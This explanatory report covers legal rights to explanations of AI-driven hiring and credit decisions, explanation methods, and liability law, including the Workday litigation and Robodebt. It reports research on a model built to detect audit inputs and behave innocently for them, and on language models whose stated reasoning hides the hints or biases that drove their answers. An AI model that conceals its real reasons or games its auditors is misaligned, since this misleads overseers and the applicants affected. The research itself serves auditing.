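California's privacy regulations will give people a right of access from January 2027. On request, a covered employer must tell a job applicant why it used an AI tool, how the tool processed her data to produce its output, and how the employer used that output in its decision. The employer has 45 days to reply and can extend this to 90. Unlike in the EU, it can withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court. The regulations will matter less for bank loans, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the main federal law on financial privacy.

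An applicant in California has to ask for this information, whereas Colorado's new law requires the organisation to provide it without being asked. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the organisation must send a plain-language notice describing the decision and the part the technology played in it. The notice also includes instructions for getting more information, correcting wrong data and requesting a human review. This helps applicants considerably if they would never have suspected that software was involved.

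The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions, and Article 22C separately requires organisations to inform people about such decisions. British courts can take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account, but it doesn't bind them. An employer owes no explanation under either rule if its recruiter genuinely reviewed the application.

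South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to plan how they will explain its results and main criteria, as far as this is technically possible. An employer that uses AI only to rank its own applicants appears to fall outside that duty. But the country's Personal Information Protection Act covers employers, and since March 2024 it has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The explanation should cover the result, the main types of personal data used and how they influenced the result.

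Data protection laws don't always give people a right to an explanation of a decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's law entitles people to a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, but not to any information about a decision.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person receives | Does she have to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated | How the system used her data to reach the result | Yes |
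| AI Act Article 86 | Based on the output of most Annex III systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
| US credit law | Refusals of credit, with or without software | Specific main reasons | No, though a lender may make her ask for the reasons |
| California's regulations | Software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The tool's purpose and logic, and how the business used its output | Yes |
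| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences an adverse decision | The decision and the technology's role | No |
| UK data protection law | Solely automated | Information about the decision; the system's logic on request | For the logic |
| South Korea's data protection law | Fully automated | The result, the main data and their influence | Yes |

### One refusal explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and accepts anyone with at least 60 points. The average applicant scores 66. One woman scores 57, and the bank turns her down. She owes €2,300 on her credit cards, while the average applicant owes €1,400, and the bank's model deducts one point for every €100 of debt. Her recent house move lowers her score by three points compared with the average, and her slightly higher income raises it by three.

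One way to explain the result is to list how much each factor contributed. In a simple model like this one, a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average. Her debt is nine hundred euros above average, so it contributes −9 points. The full explanation starts from the average score of 66 and adds each contribution: 66 − 9 − 3 + 3 = 57.

In a complex model, the effect of debt may depend on income, so debt has no single weight. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, in principle adds the facts about an applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the score. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.

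A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have altered her outcome: "With €300 less debt, you would have been accepted." This is correct because €300 less debt would have added three points, bringing her score to 60.

The bank could also write a plain statement of reasons: "We refused your application mainly because of your credit card debt, and also because you moved recently. We relied on an automated score. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision."

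| Explanation | US credit law | GDPR | Article 86, for decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | Enough if the bank names debt and length of residence as its reasons | Probably not as bare numbers | No, because it doesn't describe the score's role |
| Counterfactual | No, because it omits the recent move | Possibly enough, according to the CJEU | No, for the same reason as the list |
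| Plain statement | Enough | Enough if it also explains which data the bank used and how | Probably enough |

A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to act on, but the bank chooses which one to give. This applicant would also have reached 60 points without the recent move. An employer has the same choice. It could truthfully tell applicant 640 either that she would have ranked 95th without her career break, which would give her evidence for a discrimination claim, or that she would have ranked 98th with a master's degree. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan similarly argued in 2020 that counterfactuals and adverse-action notices both give companies considerable power over what people learn.

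Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. Górski gives the example of a borrower who learns that he would have got a loan if he were 50 or younger. He can't change his age, though he might be able to cancel some credit cards. But the explanation about age could be more useful in court, because it shows that the lender counted his age against him.

### Do these methods describe the model correctly?

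A counterfactual is easy to check, because the bank can run the altered application through its model and see whether the result changes. Lists of contributions are harder to check. LIME alters its copies of the application at random, so it can explain the same decision differently on different runs (Pathak 2026, *TRACE*), and an applicant who asked twice might get two different main reasons.

A company could also rig the explanation. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend from their race alone. When it detected one of the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP use for testing, it switched to a harmless rule. LIME usually attributed the predictions to an irrelevant factor. SHAP was harder to fool, but it could still be misled. A vendor would have to do this deliberately, but the experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on the explanation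 alone.

Even a company that wants to explain its decisions honestly can have trouble doing so. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagree about which factors mattered most, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. A lender whose methods disagree could pick the list of factors that makes it look best.

Pathak describes a fraud detection system that was more than 98% accurate, yet 23% of its decisions had no explanation of the required quality, by a measure Pathak devised. The reported figures are inconsistent, because the share of inadequate explanations supposedly grew by 0.8 percentage points a week for a year, which would have taken it above 40%. The case still illustrates that a model can be accurate while its owner can't explain many of its individual decisions.

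### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted better than those who saw no explanation, but no better than those who saw ordinary causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more.

In a 2023 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, 267 people judged the fairness of imaginary loan decisions. They thought the lender had informed them more fairly when it explained the decision, and they thought the procedure was fairer when they could appeal. Involving a human reviewer had no detectable effect. An explanation and a right of appeal therefore seem to serve different purposes, and a company that provides only one may leave people dissatisfied.

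People can feel well informed by an explanation that tells them nothing. Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some users of a nutrition app explanations that contained no information, and these users trusted the app about as much as those who got real explanations. The experiment had only 30 participants, too few to show how common the effect is, but it suggests that customer satisfaction surveys are poor evidence that a company is explaining itself properly.

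None of these three studies followed people through a real appeal, so they can't show whether an explanation helps people contest a decision effectively. According to the CJEU, that is the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

If an employer ranks CVs with a language model and then asks it why an applicant ranked low, the model will give a fluent answer, but that answer is newly generated text, not a record of how the model reached the ranking.

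In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This pushed the models towards (A) even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Their written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Models trained to reason at length before answering are better at disclosing such influences, but still unreliable. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when a hint had influenced a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

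Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several leading models CVs along with realistic details about the employer, and found that interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, but their written reasoning did not reveal this. Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions were influenced by factors they did not mention, including how formally an applicant wrote.

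An employer that passes on such reasons could misinform applicants without knowing it. The CJEU requires an explanation of what the organisation "actually applied", and American lenders must disclose their actual reasons, so a plausible explanation is not enough under either rule. The employer can test a stated reason by changing that detail of the CV and ranking it again several times. If the model's stated reason is a missing qualification but adding it does not change the ranking, the employer should not give that reason.

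### Simple models or explanations after the fact?

SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are post-hoc methods, which explain a model that has already been built. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should not rely on them for important decisions, and should instead use models simple enough to understand directly. If an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, she reasoned, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

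Rudin also disputes the common belief that simple models are less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, but a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. She suggests that companies may prefer secrecy because it is hard to charge for a model simple enough to fit on a card.

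Her argument works best for data that already consist of a few meaningful numbers, as in credit scoring. According to Górski, banks often choose simple methods for this anyway, because their staff find them easier to work with. CVs are less suitable, because the software first has to interpret free text. A vendor could still use a language model to extract facts, such as years of experience, and then apply a published points system. An applicant could correct a wrong fact and check the arithmetic. The tool might miss good candidates whose unusual talents don't fit the points system, so the vendor would have to test how many it lost.

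A simple model doesn't necessarily help people spot its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help across a series of experiments. People who saw a simple model with its workings exposed could better predict what it would do, but they were worse at noticing when it had made a serious mistake, apparently because the details distracted them.

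Górski makes a different objection, which applies to simple and complex models alike. Showing how a system reached a result does not show that the result was justified. A bank could accurately tell a 55-year-old man that his age contributed 40% towards his rejection, but he still wouldn't know whether the bank was allowed to consider his age. Górski therefore wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification. For consumer credit, that justification could draw on the EU directive, which requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances.

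A company's lawyers could write a respectable justification for a decision the software made on other grounds. An employer might tell applicant 640 that it values recent experience, which is lawful in itself, when the tool had penalised her for the break she took to raise a child. She could not judge that justification without an accurate account of what the tool did. By contrast, anyone who reads Rudin's rules for predicting arrests can see that one depends on the defendant's sex, and can ask a court whether it should.

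## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm?

A job applicant may learn from an explanation that she was denied an interview because of a career break, and a regulator may fine the employer, but to get compensation she usually has to bring her own claim. From 9 December 2026, EU law makes such claims easier for people when defective software injures them or damages their property or data. It doesn't help people who lose a job or a loan. They have to rely on data protection, discrimination and negligence law, and they mostly have to claim against the employer or bank that made the decision. In the United States, a lawsuit against the software company Workday is testing whether rejected applicants can also sue the vendor.

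### What a claimant has to prove

In a fault-based claim for compensation, such as negligence, the claimant must usually prove that the defendant failed to take proper care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the failure caused the damage. In a strict liability claim for a product, the claimant must prove a defect instead of carelessness.

Opaque software makes fault, defect and causation harder to prove. To show carelessness, the woman ranked 640th would have to say what the vendor's engineers should have done differently, without having seen their tests. To show a defect, she would need more than one bad result, because even a sound tool ranks some applicants wrongly. To show causation, she would ideally rerun the tool with the career break removed from her CV, but the vendor may have replaced the version that ranked her, and the employer may have deleted the logs.

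Even with good evidence, she might win very little. Suppose she proves that the career break moved her from 95th place to 640th, and the recruiter read only the top 100 CVs for one job. If all 100 applicants had the same chance, she lost a 1% chance of being hired. A court that asks whether she would probably have got the job will award her no lost wages, but one that puts a value on lost chances might award 1% of the salary, which is €400 for the first year of a €40,000 job. Few people would sue for that, so lawyers tend to look for many claimants or for other kinds of damage, such as distress.

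### Software as a product

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether the old rules covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. According to the preamble, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

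Suppose a man with diabetes uses a phone app to calculate his insulin doses. After an update, the app recommends twice the right dose, and he ends up in hospital. He can sue the app's developer. If the fault lay in an AI model that the developer bought from another company, he can sue that company too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If he can't identify any liable company in the EU, he can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month of his request becomes liable itself.

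A company takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement and then puts it on the market or into service. A business that only uses the product does not take on this liability, so a clinic that recommended the app would be liable only under other rules, such as those on medical negligence.

If both the developer and the model supplier are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, so he doesn't have to work out which of the many people involved caused the error. The two companies can then argue about their shares. No contract can limit what a liable company owes him, but contracts can decide who bears the final cost. For example, a company that uses a small software firm's component may agree not to recover from that firm the compensation it paid.

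### Evidence and presumptions

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This closes part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, since a manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the machine learned the behaviour on its own. The executive stuck in his lift would still not be compensated for his lost business deal, because that loss is only financial.

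The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, he can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. The company may have to compile documents that do not yet exist, and the court can tell it to present technical material in a form the patient can understand.

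The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example because it lacks a logging function the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Delivering a double dose of insulin is probably an obvious malfunction, and a dangerous drop in blood sugar is its typical result, so the patient would have a strong case without learning anything about the model.

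A smaller error would be harder to prove. Suppose the app recommended 12 units instead of 10, and he had also skipped lunch. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosed evidence, for instance because of technical complexity, the directive only requires him to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why it makes proof difficult. This lower standard will matter most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. The company can contest every presumption, and the court can reduce his compensation if his own carelessness contributed to the harm.

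### Defences and delays

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The insulin app's developer is therefore liable for its faulty update.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Developers of opaque models may argue that no known test would have revealed a particular failure. That argument would be weak if an ordinary test would have shown the wrong doses, even if it couldn't explain them. Countries can exclude the defence under certain conditions, and Finland plans to keep doing so,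 according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and member states had to write it into national law by 9 December. According to Reed Smith's count from about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, and three of them, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

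The delay matters because a person can't normally enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that has missed the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to create a new presumption. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which courts may find incompatible with the directive because it generally forbids both stricter and weaker national rules.

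### Why a refused job is different

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. In the preamble, the European Union says that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability. The diabetic patient can therefore recover the wages he lost while in hospital, but applicant 640 can't recover wages lost to a biased ranking. If the rejection made her clinically ill, she might try to claim for that illness, but she would have to persuade a court that a CV tool was unsafe, and showing that it was unfair would not be enough.

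In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law, such as claims of discrimination in recruitment. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that it did. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

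The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. Several governments had doubted that companies needed another set of rules on top of the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation. Axel Voss, who was handling the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. The decision leaves fault-based claims to 27 national systems. The proposal would have helped applicant 640 obtain the vendor's tests, but she would still have had to show what the vendor or employer did wrong.

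### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial loss or distress caused by a breach of the regulation. An employer breaches the regulation if it lets software reject 900 applicants when no exception in Article 22 applies. An applicant must prove the breach, her loss or distress, and the link between them. The employer is then liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. A vendor that merely processes CVs on the employer's instructions is liable only if it ignored those instructions or broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors.

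The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people are entitled to compensation for a breach of the GDPR only if it caused them damage, though the damage doesn't have to be serious. In September 2025 it ruled on a case in which an employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, had sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. The court held that feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that he had them and that the breach caused them. The first German court to hear the case had awarded the applicant €1,000. Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR is not meant to punish, so deliberate misconduct doesn't increase it.

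Applicant 640 could make a similar claim for distress. A claim for lost wages would require her to show that a human reader would have hired her, and her chance of being hired was perhaps 1%. She also has no claim under Article 22 if a recruiter genuinely reviewed her CV, even if the ranking was biased.

Small awards add up when many people claim. If each of the 900 applicants received €500, the employer would owe €450,000. Where national law permits it, the GDPR allows people to ask a non-profit organisation to claim compensation for them. Someone first has to find the applicants, though, and tell them what happened.

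### Discrimination law in the EU

Discrimination law serves applicant 640 better because it addresses the unfairness itself. EU directives ban discrimination in recruitment based on sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, even if the employer doesn't intend it. If an apparently neutral criterion puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A tool that penalises career breaks is clearly open to challenge on this ground.

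The burden of proof also shifts to the employer if she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. She might point to the gap between the shares of women and men who reached the top 100. She wouldn't need to know how the tool works, but she would need those figures, and only the employer and perhaps the vendor have them.

Galina Meister faced the same problem, though no software was involved. A German company twice rejected the 45-year-old Russian-born engineer without an interview or a reason. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not entitle her to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it said a national court could count a complete refusal to disclose information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. An employer that has its tool's selection rates but refuses to disclose them takes a similar risk.

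The amounts depend on national law. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination can receive up to three months' salary. For a job paying €40,000 a year, that is up to €10,000, far more than the €400 her lost chance was worth. She must normally claim in writing within two months of learning she was rejected. For refused loans, EU law bans discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin, and leaves discrimination based on age or disability to national law.

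### Is English law good enough?

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on law and technology, concluded that English courts can deal with harm from AI using existing law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises its reasoning. In most cases contract or negligence law will determine who is liable. The taskforce accepts that causation can be hard to prove when an AI system is opaque, but considers this no worse than problems the courts already face elsewhere.

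An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. For the same reason, English law does not automatically hold a company liable for harm its software causes, as it does for wrongs its employees commit. The company can still be liable for its own carelessness, or for an employee who misuses the software. A hospital, for example, has a stricter duty to ensure that its patients receive safe treatment, and the taskforce thinks it would probably be liable if AI harmed a patient, even if it chose the system carefully.

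The taskforce also sees a way around the problem of many hands. Under English law, a claimant must normally prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. But when several careless parties have contributed to one harm, a court may sometimes accept proof that each made a material contribution. Judges have done this in industrial disease cases, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they couldn't do the same for AI. It also warns that professionals could be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

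In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people without redress. It objected that the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems, and that these companies can pass liability on to their customers. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

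The taskforce considered whether a judge could decide an AI case under existing principles, and it is probably right that one could. The committee was concerned with who ends up paying and whether victims can get to court. The taskforce's answer is more reassuring for an injured patient than for a rejected applicant, because English negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss. The applicant would probably have no negligence claim against the vendor, however careless its engineers were. She could bring a discrimination claim against the employer under the Equality Act. The Act also makes agents liable, but it is unclear whether a software vendor counts as an agent.

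### How contracts shift the cost

Suppose 40 women win £5,000 each from a British employer because its ranking tool penalised career breaks. The employer owes £200,000 and wants the vendor to pay, but the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or £30,000. The employer bears at least £170,000 for a fault it did not create and perhaps could not have found.

An English court can refuse to enforce a cap on liability in a vendor's standard terms if the cap is unreasonable, but judges are reluctant to rewrite a deal between two experienced businesses. A large employer can negotiate a higher cap, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's terms, including an indemnity clause that requires the employer to reimburse the vendor for any claims applicants bring.

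These clauses don't bind the applicants, who never agreed to them. In theory, an applicant could sue the vendor for the full amount, and the vendor could then recover it from the employer. Even the EU's Product Liability Directive only stops companies from limiting what they owe the injured person, and largely leaves them free to decide between themselves who pays in the end. This protects victims as long as one of the companies can pay, but it does less for safety, because a vendor that has passed on the whole cost of its mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

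### Can a company blame its chatbot?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024 that a company is responsible for the information its chatbot gives customers. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow passengers to claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

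Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was, in the tribunal's words, "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

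Moffatt's case was easy to prove because he had a screenshot of the answer, he had relied on it, and his loss was the difference between two fares. An applicant who got the wrong closing date from a recruitment chatbot could make a similar argument, but Applicant 640 couldn't, because the ranking tool gave her no information to rely on. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to accept that a company's software is legally separate from the company.

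Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

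US federal law bans employers from discriminating, and it counts an employer's agents as employers. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be an agent of its customers. The plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that these customers had delegated a traditional hiring task to Workday's software, which rejected some candidates and recommended others. In Lin's view, it made no difference that a program did this rather than a person.

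Lin tested the argument with an imaginary vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be. But Lin did not consider a spreadsheet's maker an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

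She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, so Mobley must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups.

At that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's account was true. Given what he alleged about biased training data, she considered his rejections by many employers enough to suggest a disparity. They would be weak proof of one, because if each application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people would fail 100 times in a row by chance.

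In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country, which required Mobley to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants in this way. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

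In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law, including claims by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, so the claimants need not first show that an employer is liable. Another surviving claim concerns software that treats signs of illness as a reason to reject people. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, includes gaps in employment history among these signs. The case may therefore also matter to people with career breaks.

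### Who has the evidence in the Workday case?

Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its technology considers only qualifications and that it tests its products for bias. The claimants can't see the test results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protects the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that other companies also have lawyers direct their bias testing. That may be good legal advice, but it can keep secret the best evidence of whether a tool discriminates. Companies may find it harder to keep test results secret in Europe because, as Reed Smith points out, many EU countries do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged.

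The claimants also failed to get the applicants' data from Workday, because the data belong to its customers, some of whom had already told the claimants to ask Workday. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court reconsidered the question in July and found that Workday's contracts prevent it from freely opening its customers' accounts. The claimants did obtain official reports on the make-up of Workday's workforce, since the company uses the same tools for its own hiring.

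On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of claimants. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that 112 of the employers in question had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet the claimants describe the same rejections and silence from both. The comparison proves little, since most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. Workday's stronger point is that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

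Citing court filings, Sellers reports that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. That figure covers all of the software and doesn't show how many applications the AI features scored. No court has yet decided whether any of the tools discriminates. Lin will hear arguments about the group claims on 9 March 2027.

If her reasoning stands, the vendor in the hiring example could be liable for a ranking that marks down mothers, since its tool did the evaluating. The employer would be responsible for its own settings, such as a rule it wrote that excluded anyone with a gap of more than a year. Strydom therefore advises employers to record which features they switch on and why. Responsibility for the cut-off at 100 would be harder to assign, because the employer set the number but the vendor's tool determined which applicants made the cut.

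### What can a rejected applicant do?

In most places, a discrimination claim against the employer is the best option. The table assumes that the tool's penalty for career breaks eliminated applicant 640 from consideration.

| Place | Main claim | Against whom | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Sex discrimination; GDPR compensation if nobody reviewed her CV | Employer | Getting figures for men and women; short deadlines in some countries |
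| United Kingdom | Sex discrimination in an employment tribunal; data protection claim | Employer; the vendor's position is unclear | Same lack of figures; short deadline |
| United States (federal law) | Disparate impact | Employer, and perhaps the vendor as its agent | Proving that the tool caused the disparity |
| California | State discrimination law | Employer, and the vendor for its own conduct as an agent | Same as under federal law |
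| Colorado | State or federal discrimination law | Employer, and perhaps the vendor under federal law | She can't sue under the new law on automated decisions |
| Canada | Complaint under human rights law | Employer | Linking the rejection to her sex |
| South Korea | Compensation under data protection law; complaint to the National Human Rights Commission | Employer | The commission can only recommend a remedy |

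In the United States she normally has to complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission first, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. A federal disparate impact claim over sex discrimination can get her lost wages back or win a court order, but it can't win damages for distress. Federal agencies will probably give her little help, because a presidential order of April 2025 told them to give such claims low priority.

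Colorado's new law would not compensate her, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Colorado also gives people injured by software less protection than the EU does. In ordinary injury cases there, each defendant normally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury held the insulin app's developer 70% responsible and the model supplier 30%, and the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would collect only 30% of his damages. In the EU, a supplier liable for the same damage would owe him the full amount.

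South Korea's AI Basic Act has no compensation scheme of its own. Under the country's data protection law, however, an employer whose breach causes damage must prove that it did not act deliberately or carelessly, so the applicant does not have to prove fault, which is the hardest part of a fault-based claim.

A missed deadline can defeat a claim as easily as weak evidence can. In Germany, applicant 640 has only two months to claim, and the employer can take a month to answer her request for data. She therefore needs to keep the rejection email, ask at once how the employer used software, and contact a union or equality body before she knows whether she has a case. British tribunals have traditionally allowed three months, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending this to six.

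## How are public bodies held to account for their automated decisions?

Some governments have written extra rules for their own software because people cannot choose a different tax office or welfare agency, the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. Canada's rules are the most detailed. Federal departments must score the risks of an automated system before they use it, and they have stricter duties when the score is higher. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have narrower rules. Australia still has no general law, despite a scandal that cost its government more than A$2.4 billion.

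### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services compared past payments with annual incomes in tax records, often by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would apply that average to every fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing, and would calculate a debt. She would need old payslips to disprove it. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

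The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). One of them, Melbourne mother Felicity de Somerville, told reporters for Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) that the welfare agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

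Australia's Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. The total cost to the government now exceeds all the debts the scheme raised. In September Parliament passed a law to stop the new payments from reducing recipients' benefits, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

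A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, misled officials of another department who were helping to prepare a Cabinet submission in 2015, according to Information Age. Serena Wilson, a senior official in that other department, misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, according to Kate Chaney MP's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges.

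Social security law in effect required the department running Australia's Robodebt scheme to find out what someone had earned in each fortnight before demanding money, which is why the debts were unlawful. Following that requirement would have stopped the scheme. A duty to consult lawyers would not have been enough, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income across fortnights did not fit the law. Someone outside the department needed to see that advice before the launch.

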